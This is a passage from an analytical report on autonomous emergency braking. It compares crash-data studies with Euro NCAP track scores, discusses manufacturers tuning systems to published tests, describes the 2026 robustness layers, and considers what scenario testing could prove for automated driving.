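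*The safety effect of increased pedestrian protection, autonomous emergency braking for pedestrians* (Rizzi, Amin and colleagues, 2024) used the same Swedish database but got a different result. On roads with limits up to 50 km/h, pedestrians hit by cars with emergency braking had a 44 percent lower average risk of an impairment that permanently affects daily life. The study matched the cars more closely by size, age and the softness of the front. But it included only 135 pedestrians hit by equipped cars, and the other study only 138, so neither result is secure.

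### Do better scores mean fewer crashes?

*AEB Performance in the UK; A Decade of Development*, by Sari, Brookes and Avery of Thatcham, is the closest test of Euro NCAP's own braking scores. It compares results from Euro NCAP's low-speed test with British insurance claims from 2009 to 2015. Average track scores rose by 72 percent between 2012 and 2016, and the latest cars scored close to 100 percent. Cars whose systems also worked at higher speeds or for pedestrians generally scored better than cars with only low-speed systems.

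The researchers then compared claims for four models with claims for similar cars without emergency braking:

| Car | System | Damage to others | Injury to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo XC60 | Low speed only | −9% | −26% |
| Volvo V40 | Low speed only | −19% | −28% |
| Volkswagen Golf | Low and higher speeds | −24% | −20% |
| Nissan Qashqai | Low and higher speeds | −30% | −38% |

The two broader systems reduced damage claims more than the two low-speed ones, as their track scores would suggest. Injury claims show no such pattern. The paper's summary gives a 38 percent reduction in injury claims for a broader system and 28 percent for a low-speed one, but the 38 percent figure is for the Qashqai alone. The Golf, which had the other broader system, had a smaller reduction than either of the Volvos with low-speed systems.

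Four models are too few to establish a link, and the estimates were still changing. An earlier analysis found that the Golf had 45 percent fewer injury claims, but two more years of data reduced the estimate to 20 percent.

A comparison within one model avoids some of these problems. Some V40 buyers chose an optional pack with higher-speed braking and lane support. When their cars needed repairs, the average bill was 9 percent lower than for other V40s. The better braking may have made crashes milder, but lane support may also have contributed, and people who pay for a safety pack may drive more carefully.

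Sari and colleagues concluded that there was a "disparity" between track and road performance. Its size is hard to state because a track score and a reduction in claims measure different things. Insurance claims also cover parking knocks, side impacts and other crashes that a forward braking system can't prevent, so even a system that earned a perfect score and prevented every rear-end crash could not eliminate claims.

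American data offer a much larger sample but use NHTSA's tests instead of Euro NCAP's. In one test, a car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) approaches a target moving at 20 mph (32 km/h) and must brake by itself. PARTS found that models that failed this test prevented fewer rear-end crashes than the average equipped vehicle. The same was true of models that failed a test of whether the car adds braking force when the driver brakes too gently.

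This is the best evidence that track results give some information about performance on the road, though mainly about the worst systems. PARTS drew no conclusion about whether cars that avoided the target did better than cars that hit it but slowed enough to pass. Models with no test result did better than the average, so other differences between models can be as large as the one under study.

Scores also cannot predict how cars will differ in traffic when every car gets the same score. IIHS used to test emergency braking at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h). By the time it dropped this test at the end of 2022, every car it tested had the top rating. A harder test then separated small SUVs that would have received the same rating before, with three rated marginal and four rated poor.

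Euro NCAP's scores for crash protection have a better record. Rizzi and colleagues found that pedestrians hit by cars with 28 to 36 points in the head and leg impact tests had a 48 percent lower average risk of an impairment that affects daily life than those hit by cars with 1 to 9 points. One reason may be that a soft bonnet works the same way in every impact, while a braking system must first detect the person.

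Amin and colleagues go further and write that neither legal nor consumer braking tests seem valid for real-life conditions. Their evidence is the gap between the 20 percent reduction and what others had predicted. They did not compare cars with different scores, so high-scoring systems might still outperform low-scoring ones even if both fall short.

To settle this for pedestrians, researchers would need many more crashes. If high-scoring cars prevented 25 percent of pedestrian crashes and low-scoring cars prevented 15 percent, researchers would need about 1,000 pedestrian crashes in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, even with unlimited comparison crashes. The Swedish study had 438 across all equipped cars. The American study had 4,168, but Euro NCAP tests the European versions of cars. Researchers would therefore have to pool data from several European countries,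 as Fildes and colleagues did for rear-end crashes.

### Fatal crashes in Finland

The analysis that Finland sent to the UN drafting group in April is the Finnish Crash Data Institute's *Analysis of AEB Fitted Passenger Cars in Fatal Road Crashes in Finland* (2026). It covers 75 crashes from 2018 to 2023. The emergency braking system began to brake in only two of them. The institute identified these reasons, among others:

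| Circumstance | Crashes |
|---|---|
| An oncoming vehicle hit a car that was not at fault | 14 |
| The driver's own actions prevented the system from braking | 8 |
| The system could not detect crossing traffic | 7 |
| The speed or the type of obstacle was outside the system's limits | 6 |
| The system could not detect large animals | 2 |
| The system could not detect pedestrians | 1 |

A sample of fatal crashes leaves out the cases in which emergency braking saved someone's life, so 2 out of 75 can't be read as a success rate.

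Suppose 150 conflicts would each have killed someone in a car without the system. In equipped cars, the system prevents 75 of these deaths. In the other 75 cases, it brakes only twice, both times too late. Investigators of the fatal crashes would therefore find braking in 2 out of 75 cases, even though the system had halved the number of deaths. They could find the same proportion if the system had prevented no deaths. To find out whether it prevents deaths, they would need to compare equipped cars with unequipped ones, as was done for the American estimate of 41.8 percent fewer serious and fatal rear-end crashes.

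The sample is more useful for showing how the systems fail. The institute concluded that the systems had worked as designed within their known limits. If so, preventing most of the remaining deaths would require systems with wider limits, and stricter checks for defects would help little.

### Conflicts that the tests left out

Crossing and oncoming traffic account for 21 of the Finnish crashes. Euro NCAP added both to its tests in 2023, the last year of the sample, so manufacturers had designed nearly all these cars before the tests awarded points for handling such conflicts. Braking also has limited value against an oncoming car, because it slows only one of the two vehicles. Euro NCAP has no animal target, which matters in Finland because the country has many elk.

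The target's shape may be another cause. Euro NCAP's soft car represents a small hatchback, and PARTS found emergency braking less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a lorry. These estimates rest on small samples, but Euro NCAP's own research also found that some older systems failed to identify stationary trucks and trailers, according to Fleet.ie's *Euro NCAP reveals fatal flaws in trailer underrun safety*.

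Track scores can also depend on how the two cars are aligned. Sari and colleagues examined photographs of cars damaged in front-to-rear crashes and found damage across the full width in only 48 percent of cases. In 11 percent, the overlap was less than a quarter of the car's width. Euro NCAP tested only full overlap at the time. In provisional trials, one system with a camera and radar performed 40 percent worse at 40 percent overlap than at full overlap. Euro NCAP has tested overlaps down to 50 percent since 2018, which still leaves out the narrowest impacts.

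### Darkness and weather

Most fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night, and earlier IIHS research found that automatic braking for pedestrians had a negligible effect on dark roads. The overall 27 percent reduction therefore came mostly from crashes in better light, which are less often fatal.

The Swedish data are more encouraging but can't rule out the same problem. Amin and colleagues estimated that pedestrian crashes fell by 17 percent (±18 percentage points) in darkness, compared with 20 percent in daylight. Cyclist crashes in darkness fell by an estimated 20 percent (±25 percentage points). They suggest that newer sensors may explain why they found an effect where earlier studies had not, but their estimates for darkness are also consistent with no effect.

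AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that in track tests by the American motoring association AAA, cars avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60 percent in 2025. Crash data haven't yet shown that the technology is significantly reducing night-time crashes. The article draws that conclusion from the track results, which aren't enough to establish it.

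Weather has a clearer effect on braking for vehicles than on braking for pedestrians. PARTS found that braking was less effective in rear-end crashes on wet roads, in bad weather, in darkness and on bends. Longer stopping distances on wet tarmac would explain some of this. In Sweden, however, the estimated reduction in pedestrian crashes was larger in rain, fog and snow (34 percent) than in good visibility (17 percent). This difference is probably due to chance, because the margins of error overlap and only 64 of the bad-weather crashes involved equipped cars.

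### Clothing

IIHS normally dresses its pedestrian dummies in a black top and blue trousers, as Euro NCAP does, but it changed the clothes for a study published in January 2025. It drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing in the dark, with different amounts of street lighting. The table gives the average percentage by which two of the cars reduced their speed when using low beams.

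| Car | Street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Two of the three cars did not slow at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, in a pattern similar to that on American road workers' clothing. The strips help human drivers recognise a moving person but probably interfered with the sensors. The third car, a Subaru Forester, hit the dummy in only one run, so the problem is not inherent in the technology.

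The earlier ratings had put these cars in the right order. In the institute's standard night test, the Forester had earned the top grade and the CR-V the slightly lower grade of "advanced" (the CX-5 had no night rating). But an "advanced" grade would give a road worker no reason to expect that the car would not brake at all.

More light also made some results worse. The CR-V cut its speed by 95 percent for a dummy in white clothes at 10 lux, but by only 62 percent at 20 lux. A tester therefore can't assume that a car that copes with a dark scene will cope with a brighter one.

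These runs reveal a weakness without showing how many crashes it causes. For that, police would have to record what pedestrians were wearing.

### Speed

At 50 km/h, a car may begin full braking just in time to stop before an obstacle. If it began full braking the same fraction of a second before impact at 90 km/h, it would still hit the obstacle at 60 km/h. Emergency braking should therefore prevent fewer crashes on fast roads.

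Crash data don't show this simple pattern. PARTS found lower effectiveness where speed limits were lower. In Sweden, Amin and colleagues found a larger reduction in cyclist crashes on roads with limits of 60 km/h or more (43 percent) than on slower ones (18 percent), though the estimate for faster roads is based on only 19 crashes with equipped cars. Speed limits are also a poor guide to how fast a car was going when the conflict began, since it may have been in slow traffic on a motorway or speeding in a town.

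Tests at higher speeds still expose weak systems. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* reports that every car with a poor rating hit a centred motorcycle target at 31 mph (50 km/h). In 37 mph (60 km/h) tests with a car target, most of them also failed to slow enough to qualify for the next test.

### Drivers who override the system

In eight of the Finnish crashes, the driver's own input prevented the system from braking. Designers let drivers override the system because they may be trying to escape the danger. Nobody reacts to the target on the track, so a frightened driver who swerves or presses the wrong pedal may prevent braking that would have stopped the car in the test. Amin and colleagues likewise suggest that the systems may not fit what drivers do before a crash, but their data didn't include drivers' actions.

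### False activations and systems switched off

Manufacturers may also make their systems cautious about braking, to avoid needless stops. Amin and colleagues give this as one possible explanation for the low effectiveness in Sweden. It is plausible because needless stops could far outnumber justified ones. Suppose that a car passes 20,000 people near the kerb each year, and that once in 50 years someone steps out too late for the driver to react. If the system brakes for one in every 10,000 people because it wrongly predicts they will step out, it makes two needless emergency stops a year, or 100 for every justified one. A system that requires stronger evidence before braking will make fewer needless stops but will sometimes brake too late.

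Crash records can't show how often false activations happen, because most of them don't end in a crash. False activations can also distort estimates of effectiveness, because induced exposure counts the rear-end crashes they cause as evidence that the equipped cars spent more time in traffic. In the invented example, other vehicles hit the equipped cars from behind 200 times. If false activations caused 10 of those crashes, the correct comparison figure is 190, and the true reduction in striking crashes is 37 percent, not 40 percent.

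Some drivers also switch the system off. PARTS knew which vehicles were built with emergency braking, but not whether it was on when they crashed. Its figures therefore measure the effect of fitting the system, and the effect when it is on must be somewhat larger. If one driver in ten had switched it off, a measured reduction of 49 percent would mean a 54 percent reduction among those who left it on.

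Drivers are unlikely to have switched the system off often enough to explain the poor results for pedestrians. If a system prevented 60 percent of pedestrian crashes when it was on, two-thirds of drivers would have to switch it off to bring the measured reduction down to 20 percent. Under UN Regulation No. 152, a driver who dislikes the system would also have to switch it off again for every trip.

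## Tuning to the test and the 2026 change to variable scenarios

Pedestrian braking has performed much better on the track than on the road. This may be partly because manufacturers develop these systems for the published tests, so the systems cope less well with situations that differ from the tests. Euro NCAP staff say some manufacturers have designed for the tests, and the organisation redesigned its crash avoidance tests for 2026 partly in response.

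### Tuning, cheating and good engineering

Tuning to the test means adjusting a system to do well in the published test cases without improving it as much in similar situations on the road. Suppose engineers prepare two cars for a test in which a pedestrian dummy walks across an empty track at 5 km/h, and both cars avoid it. The first car also avoids dummies that walk at 4 or 7 km/h or pass a parked car, but the second hits them. The fixed test gives both cars the same score, although only the work on the first car carries over to ordinary traffic.

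A manufacturer cheats if it submits a car that differs from the ones it sells, or if the car's software recognises a test and behaves differently, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. A car tuned to the test is the same car that customers buy, and the tuning breaks no rule.

The two can be hard to tell apart. Any braking system has to balance missed pedestrians against false alarms. In the standard tests, Euro NCAP's adult dummy always wears the same clothes and crosses an empty track at a steady speed. An engineer could make the system brake early for figures that match this pattern and wait for stronger evidence before braking for any others. The car would score well and seldom annoy its owner with false alarms, because few real pedestrians match the pattern. The software would never check whether it was in a test, but the result would be much the same as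 if it did.

Tuning doesn't have to be deliberate. A team with a deadline may calibrate a system until the car passes the tests and then move on to the next model. A large drop in performance after a small change to a test therefore suggests that the manufacturer developed the system too narrowly, but it doesn't show whether this was deliberate.

### What Euro NCAP's staff say

Auto Express's *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up* quotes Adriano Palao, who manages Euro NCAP's technical work on driver assistance. Palao said in 2025 that some manufacturers were "sub-optimising" their systems to do well in the tests rather than on the road. He compared the rating to a game whose rules players can learn to beat. He said others engineer consistently for real traffic.

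Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, blames the form of the tests. In *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*, Smy reports him saying that Euro NCAP had spent 30 years on "single point" test cases, such as one speed and one overlap. Engineers whose job is to deliver five stars will optimise for those points, which he called "the downside of Euro NCAP".

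Neither man named a manufacturer or said how common the practice was, and both were explaining why new protocols were needed. But they were also casting doubt on ratings their own organisation had published for years, which makes the admission more credible.

### Small changes to two familiar tests

Palao said that Euro NCAP reached this view after it began varying its own tests. Palao, Schram and colleagues, in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, describe experiments with four unnamed cars. The researchers took two standard tests, an adult running across from the farside and a stationary car ahead, and made small changes to each:

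| What changed | Crossing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|
| Road and roadside | Speed bump, parked car, roadside object, traffic cones, car stopped in the oncoming lane | Speed bump, parked car, roadside object, traffic cones |
| The target | High-visibility jacket, dark dress, legs held still, jogging on the spot | Turned by 45, 135 or 180 degrees |
| Other people | Second pedestrian, cyclist who partly hides the pedestrian | Cyclist, person jogging on the spot |
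| Steering | Test car weaves by about 0.2 or 0.4 metres | Test car weaves slightly |

Some cars that scored highly in the standard tests braked much less after such changes. In tests with crossing pedestrians and cyclists, the changes that reduced braking included traffic cones along the car's path, objects that partly hid the pedestrian, and a car parked on the nearside while a cyclist crossed from the farside. Turning the target slightly or rearranging the scene could also have a disproportionately large effect, though only on certain cars.

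Some of these changes test for tuning better than others. A traffic cone beside the lane does not shorten the distance in which the car has to stop, so a system that interprets the scene correctly should brake as before. Worse performance after a change like this is the best evidence that a system depends on the details of the test. A half-hidden pedestrian, by contrast, is harder for any system to detect. A system may even be designed not to brake for a car turned by 180 degrees, because an oncoming car on a bend can briefly appear straight ahead, and braking for it would be a false alarm.

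Palao and colleagues graded each change by the share of runs it affected, from none to all. The grades show how often a car did worse but not how much faster it hit the target. Testing four cars can establish that the problem exists but not how many models have it. The researchers call their work exploratory and qualitative.

In their wider research, most systems coped with moderate changes in speed and impact location. Performance fell when the system had less time to react, for example when a hidden pedestrian was due to meet the car at 25 percent of its width. Changes to the target's speed, direction or starting point caused large drops in performance more often than changes to its surroundings did. Lane-keeping systems were generally stable but had trouble when the researchers moved the point where an oncoming car would hit. In the test with a cyclist and an opening door, another parked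 car could partly block the rear corner radar.

A companion study, *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, by Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, examined the sensors alone. The researchers fitted one camera and one radar to a saloon and compared how each detected a car target in standard and altered tests. Darkness greatly reduced how often the camera detected the target and how accurately it measured distance and speed. Turning the target made the camera less likely to detect it beyond 100 metres. The changes hardly affected the radar.

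Neither sensor detected crossing cars early enough to be useful. As with crossing cyclists, the field of view was too narrow. A car approaching the junction at the same speed stays 45 degrees to one side, and the camera covered only about 26 degrees.

Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by recalibrating the control software, which they pay for once, without buying better sensors for every car. That makes quick progress more likely, but a manufacturer could also recalibrate for the new published variations and little else, which would still be tuning to the test, with a larger set of tests.

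### Ranges and layers

Euro NCAP spent three years developing the new design with test laboratories and manufacturers. They chose variations that occur in real crashes, that challenge current systems and that a laboratory can repeat.

Each scenario now has a grid of speeds and impact locations. The **Standard Range** covers the basic cases, and the **Extended Range** adds harder ones, such as higher speeds or smaller overlaps. A **robustness layer** varies a further condition, such as walking speed or headlamp glare. For frontal collisions and lane departures, about 80 percent of the score comes from the Standard Range, 10 percent from the Extended Range and 10 percent from the robustness layers. Low-speed collision tests have the wider ranges but no robustness layers yet.

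The scenario with a braking car ahead used to have four test cases, all at 50 km/h and with full overlap. It now has eleven speed combinations and seven impact locations, which make 77 cases if every speed combination applies to every location, so a manufacturer can no longer prepare for this scenario by tuning a car to four cases.

As before, the manufacturer predicts a colour for each case and Euro NCAP checks a random sample. Under Euro NCAP's July 2026 protocol, the laboratory runs three to five cases per scenario from the Standard Range and two from the Extended Range. The penalty for a wrong prediction is now much harsher. If the manufacturer made its predictions without approved simulations, a scenario keeps 67 percent of its Standard Range score when one of three Standard Range runs falls short, and none of it when two do.

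Exaggeration therefore lowers a manufacturer's score on average. Suppose a car deserves 80 percent in a scenario, but the manufacturer claims 85 percent by raising one case in five by a single colour. Three random runs would miss all the false claims 51 percent of the time, hit one 38 percent of the time and hit more than one 10 percent of the time. The average score would be about 65 percent, compared with 80 percent for an honest prediction.

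The sampling is a poorer test of whether the car brakes reliably. After a failed run, the manufacturer can pay for two more, and if the car passes both, the failure no longer counts. A car that fails one run in ten would fail a given check only 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²) = 1.9 percent of the time.

Laboratories test five of the layers on the track. If a change makes the case easier than the standard one or leaves it about as hard, the car must do at least as well as predicted. If the change makes the case clearly harder, the car only has to avoid a red result.

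| Layer | Example | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver input | A person takes over the steering from the robot four seconds before impact | As predicted |
| Target's speed | Crossing pedestrian walks 2 km/h slower | As predicted |
| | Crossing pedestrian walks 3 km/h faster | Not red |
| Target's braking | Car ahead brakes 2 m/s² harder | Not red |
| Starting position | Crossing pedestrian starts 25 percent closer | Not red |
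| Direction | Pedestrian crosses at an angle, up to 20 degrees off | As predicted |

Even small changes of this kind can have a large effect. A nearside pedestrian normally starts four metres from the middle of the car's path. One who starts a metre closer and walks at 5 km/h gets there about 0.7 seconds sooner. That is a large difference, because a car travelling at 50 km/h must begin full braking 0.77 seconds before impact to stop in time. The driver input layer removes the precision of the steering robot. To keep the test driver from reacting to the target, the protocol suggests that the driver look at a phone or the car's screen.

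For each scenario, Euro NCAP randomly picks one of the track-tested layers that the manufacturer has claimed, and the laboratory adds it to the Standard Range runs. If the car does worse than required, it loses credit for that layer, and the laboratory repeats the run and finishes the scenario without it. If the same layer fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, the car loses credit for it in every scenario with that road user. A car can earn points for layers only if it has at least half the Standard Range points in that scenario, so those points can't make up for poor basic performance.

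If a car's software can't handle one of the four track-tested layers for a crossing pedestrian, the car has a one-in-four chance of being tested on that layer in a given scenario. Laboratories apply only one layer at a time. Real crashes often combine darkness, rain and roadside clutter, and a system that handles each separately may still fail when they occur together.

The protocol also lets a car react less readily when its cabin sensors indicate that the driver is attentive. The laboratory then tests the car with a distracted driver or with the sensor covered. In the Extended Range, a car can earn the points even if it does nothing for an attentive driver. This allowance should reduce needless braking, but some scores therefore reflect only what the car does when the driver is distracted or its sensors can't detect whether the driver is attentive.

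### What a fragile car loses

Frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 points in the Crash Avoidance stage. About 48 of these depend on the Standard Range, 6 on the Extended Range and 6 on the layers. A car that failed every frontal layer would need about 85 percent of the other 94 points to reach the 80 that five stars will require from 2027.

That can change the star rating of a car near the threshold. ANCAP, Euro NCAP's partner in Australia and New Zealand, gave the BMW iX3 83 percent for Crash Avoidance. If a car with that score lost another 6 points, it would have 77 percent, enough for five stars in 2026 but not in 2027. A car scoring in the 90s could fail every frontal layer and still keep its five stars.

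A single failed layer barely lowers the score. If the 60 points are spread evenly over the 21 frontal scenarios, each scenario is worth about 3 points. In a 3-point scenario, the Standard Range is worth 2.4 points, so one wrong prediction in three runs loses 0.8. The layers are worth 0.3 points together, and a scenario with a crossing pedestrian has ten of them, so one failed layer loses 0.03. An engineer with a spare week would gain far more points by working on the basic cases.

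The rules for these checks also do little to discourage optimistic claims about layers. If a manufacturer claims a layer that the car can't handle and Euro NCAP happens to pick it, the car loses the points for that layer, which it would not have earned anyway. The harsh penalties for wrong predictions apply only to the two ranges.

Palao and colleagues concede that a car can still get a moderate to good rating with limited robustness. They describe the layers' low weight as a first step and expect later protocols to raise it. The 48 points for the Standard Range also now depend on many more combinations of speed and impact location than before, and Euro NCAP draws its checks from all of them. For now, these wider grids probably do more against tuning than the layers do.

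### Evidence that manufacturers supply themselves

The remaining layers concern what the sensors can detect. They cover other types of vehicle, unusual colours and clothing, bad weather, darkness, low sun, headlamp glare, roadside clutter and different obstructions. Euro NCAP doesn't routinely test these on a track and relies mainly on evidence from the manufacturer.

Layers assessed on the manufacturer's evidence make up most of the robustness score. They account for 122 of the 177 combinations of scenario and layer that the protocol lists for the 21 frontal scenarios. If all scenarios counted equally, a car that failed every track-tested layer but came with acceptable documents would still earn about 4 of the 6 points.

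Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) lists the data the manufacturer should submit, including the distance driven, the share of it at night or on wet roads, the detection rate and the rate of false braking. The manufacturer may leave fields blank if the figures are unavailable or commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP judges whether the manufacturer has made "reasonable and appropriate efforts" to validate the system, and does not compare the figures with a benchmark or with those of other manufacturers. None of this wording appears in the *Field Data Template* (2025), in which Euro NCAP simply expected manufacturers to have collected evidence in real conditions.

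For each layer and type of road user, the manufacturer also provides at least three video clips, each three to five seconds long, in which the system classifies the road user correctly. Three clips are weak evidence because the manufacturer chooses them. A system that recognised a cyclist in fog only one time in ten could supply three successes after about thirty encounters. The clips show recognition but not braking, and the manufacturer merely declares that the car's strategy for avoiding a collision stays the same in these conditions.

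Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is "not fully independent" for these layers and call the arrangement transitional. One practical reason for it is that a laboratory can't arrange for fog or a low sun. Perez and colleagues also point out that changing a dummy's appearance may stop sensors from recognising it as a person, which would make the result meaningless. As a result, Euro NCAP has the least independent evidence about darkness, weather and appearance, where crash data and other track tests give the most cause for doubt.

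Euro NCAP can ask a laboratory to check on the track how a car handles darkness, headlamp glare, clutter and obstructions. *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes the set-ups, including 18 arrangements of clutter for crossing pedestrians and cyclists. In one, a second pedestrian stands 1 to 1.5 metres from the crossing pedestrian's path. Others use bollards, parked bicycles, a rubbish bin or a dark SUV. For headlamp glare, a stationary car faces the test car from the next lane at night with its low beams on.

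Many of these details come from real crash sites. Petersson and colleagues, whose project advised Euro NCAP on the set-ups, sorted the posts they found there into three thicknesses of about 23 cm for street lamps, 12 cm for traffic lights and 7 cm for signs. The bulletin uses the same three thicknesses. In about a fifth of the crashes recorded by Volvo's cars, another pedestrian or cyclist was within 7 metres of the person hit.

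Manufacturers can practise these set-ups too, because they are public. A system that handled all 18 would be better than one that handled only an empty track, but it might still fail beside a hedge or a market stall. Euro NCAP could check for this with a few unpublished set-ups, though manufacturers would then have more reason to complain that they had not known what the car had to do.

### Checks on public roads

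Of Euro NCAP's tests, the one for speed-limit recognition has moved furthest from the track. What Car?'s *First cars to tackle stricter Euro NCAP safety tests awarded five-star ratings* reports that each car now covers at least 2,000 km on public roads while testers check whether it detects the limits and warns drivers who exceed them. Smy adds that the drives take place in several European countries and in Australia and New Zealand.

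Tuning a system to the test is hard on a long and varied route, since a system that reads signs correctly along 2,000 km of ordinary road is likely to do so elsewhere. ETSC stresses that these systems depend on accurate maps as well as cameras, and a map error would never show up on a test track.

The method suits speed limits because a car passes many signs and the correct limit is always known. It would not work for emergency braking, because in 2,000 km a car will probably meet no pedestrian who steps out too late for the driver to react. A drive of that length could at most reveal a system that often brakes for no reason.

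### The first ratings under the new rules

The BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT were the first cars rated under the 2026 protocols, and both got five stars. Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026), published in July, takes this as a sign that European and Chinese manufacturers have adapted to the harder tests. *Euro NCAP 2026 crash test results have been published* (Alexandrova, 2026) reports that three more Chinese cars, the Aion UT, Geely E2 and Leapmotor B05, got five stars in September. *Euro NCAP 2026* (Hesse, 2026) reports that nine of ten cars got five stars in November and the tenth, the Nissan Leaf, got four.

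That makes 14 five-star ratings out of 15 in these three rounds. Manufacturers may have made their systems more robust, as Euro NCAP hoped. But the threshold for Crash Avoidance is only 70 points in 2026, and a car can reach it without earning any points for the layers. Manufacturers that were confident of a good result may also have put their cars forward first. It is therefore impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether tuning has declined. To find out, Euro NCAP would have to repeat its experiments with traffic cones and rotated targets on the new cars, preferably with changes that the manufacturers had not seen in a protocol.

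### Plans for 2029

Van Ratingen wants to replace fixed test cases with a "domain definition", under which Euro NCAP may test anything between two speeds or two configurations. Palao and colleagues describe a similar plan for 2029 and later. Manufacturers would declare the range of speeds, impact locations and angles in which a system works, and Euro NCAP would test it across combinations of these, with weather and lighting added. The layers would extend to low-speed collisions and probably carry more weight.

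On-road drives are due to cover other assistance systems from 2029. Euro NCAP also intends to use artificial intelligence and data from real traffic to generate more scenarios.

No laboratory could run all the combinations, because ten layers taken two at a time already give 45 pairs for each case in the grid. Palao and colleagues therefore expect to rely more on simulation, but simulated sensors may not behave like real ones. Petersson and colleagues write that sensor models that can reproduce the effects of clutter are still under development.

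More variation also makes ratings harder to compare. If one car is tested with a faster pedestrian and another with one who starts closer, some of the difference in their scores is due to luck. Euro NCAP can reduce that luck by running more tests, which costs more, or by narrowing the variations, which makes it easier for manufacturers to tune cars to the test.

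## Which parts of the precedent carry over to automated driving

An authority that wants to judge automated cars by staging conflicts can point to Euro NCAP's experience with emergency braking. The argument from that precedent has four premises:

1. A finite set of scenarios can stand for the situations that matter on the road.
2. A car's results in those scenarios predict how safe it is in traffic.
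3. Published grades push manufacturers to improve their cars.
4. Tests that work in a consumer programme can become law.

Each premise is at least partly true of emergency braking, where a human drives, but the case is different when nobody supervises the car.

### A backup compared with a driver

Emergency braking acts only after a driver has failed to react, so it can miss many conflicts and still make a car safer. An automated system has to handle every conflict itself. Suppose that over some distance a car meets 1,000 conflicts that would end in a collision if nobody reacted, and that a human driver mishandles one of them. (These figures are invented.)

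| Who drives | What the system handles | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Human without emergency braking | Nothing | 1 |
| Human with emergency braking | Half the conflicts that the driver mishandles | 0.5 |
| Automated system | 99% of all conflicts | 10 |
| Automated system | 99.9% of all conflicts | 1 |
| Automated system | 99.95% of all conflicts | 0.5 |

Emergency braking acts when the driver has failed to, so even if it fails half the time, it halves the number of collisions. An automated system replaces the driver, so if it fails one time in a hundred where a driver would fail one time in a thousand, it multiplies the number of collisions by ten.

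The number of conflicts can change too. An automated car creates a new conflict if it stops in a motorway lane because it mistakes a plastic bag for an obstacle, or if it pulls out into a gap that is too small. It may also avoid conflicts that a human driver would have had, for example by keeping a longer distance from the car ahead. The expected number of collisions is the number of conflicts multiplied by the share that the system mishandles. A scenario test measures only that share, because the tester sets up the conflict. Two automated cars could therefore get the same score even if one had conflicts three times as often as the other.

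In assisted driving, the law deals with conflicts the system misses by keeping a human in charge. Under the UN rule on EUR-Lex, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must monitor the surroundings permanently. At Level 3, a person must still take over when the system alerts them, but someone reading a phone can't do so in the fraction of a second a sudden conflict allows.

A manufacturer could reply that an automated car can also have emergency braking as a separate backup system. This helps if the two systems fail for different reasons. If the main system mishandles 1 percent of conflicts and the backup independently misses half of those, the car mishandles only 0.5 percent. But if both rely on the same camera, a low sun can blind both at once, and the figure could stay close to 1 percent. An authority would need evidence about such shared failures, which separate test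 scores for the two systems don't provide.

### Choosing scenarios for a car that chooses its own path

The best defence of the first premise is that an automated car needs to handle only the conditions in its operational design domain. A motorway system will seldom meet a child running out between parked cars, so its testers can leave that scenario out. Euro NCAP's *Vision 2030*, a strategy paper from 2022, takes this view and considers many of the existing tests meaningful for self-driving cars if the requirements fit the operational design domain.

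The same paper points out that these domains differ between vehicles, which makes results hard to compare. A system that works only on dry motorways at up to 60 km/h needs different tests from one that works in rain at up to 130 km/h, and the more limited car could easily get the better score.

Even a narrow domain contains situations that nobody has listed. An automated system that drives only on motorways may encounter a mattress in the road, a police officer waving traffic onto the hard shoulder, or temporary lane markings that contradict the old ones. The designers of an emergency braking system can leave most of these to the driver. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that even their expanded tests for emergency braking and lane support capture only a subset of real traffic, and automated driving is a much larger task.

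An automated car can also change the test conditions by adjusting its own driving. Emergency braking tests fix the car's path and speed until the system reacts, so every car meets the pedestrian dummy in the same way. An automated car might detect the parked cars and slow to 30 km/h, and a dummy timed for 50 km/h would then cross well ahead of it. Slowing down is sensible, but the laboratory would learn nothing about how the car brakes in an emergency.

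The laboratory could retime the dummy to force a conflict, but then each car would face a different test. It could instead score the whole approach, including the decision to slow down. It would then have to decide how much caution is enough, since a car that always drives very slowly will avoid every dummy but obstruct other traffic.

### What 77 passes would prove

Suppose a laboratory solves these problems and draws 77 test cases at random from all the conflicts an automated car will meet, and the car passes every case. (The 2026 grid for a braking car ahead also has up to 77 cases.)

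If the car fails in a share p of all conflicts, the chance that it passes 77 random cases is (1 − p)⁷⁷. This chance falls to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) = 3.8%

Even though the car passed all 77 cases, its failure rate could be as high as about 3.9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This limit comes from the rule of three, a common shortcut that divides three by the number of cases.

In the invented example, a failure rate of 3.9 percent would mean 39 collisions for every one a human driver has, though the true rate may be much lower. To show that the car mishandles no more than one conflict in 1,000, the laboratory would need 3,000 random cases without a failure. To show that it matches a human with emergency braking, the laboratory would need 6,000.

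At one run every ten minutes, day and night, 3,000 runs would take three weeks. The number of runs is therefore manageable, but the calculation also makes assumptions that are much harder to satisfy:

- **The cases are a random sample of real conflicts.** Nobody has a list of all the conflicts that an automated car will meet, least of all those that it will cause. Euro NCAP's grid isn't a random sample of traffic, because its designers chose the speeds and impact locations. A car that passes all 77 cells has passed those cells, and no failure rate for the road follows from that.
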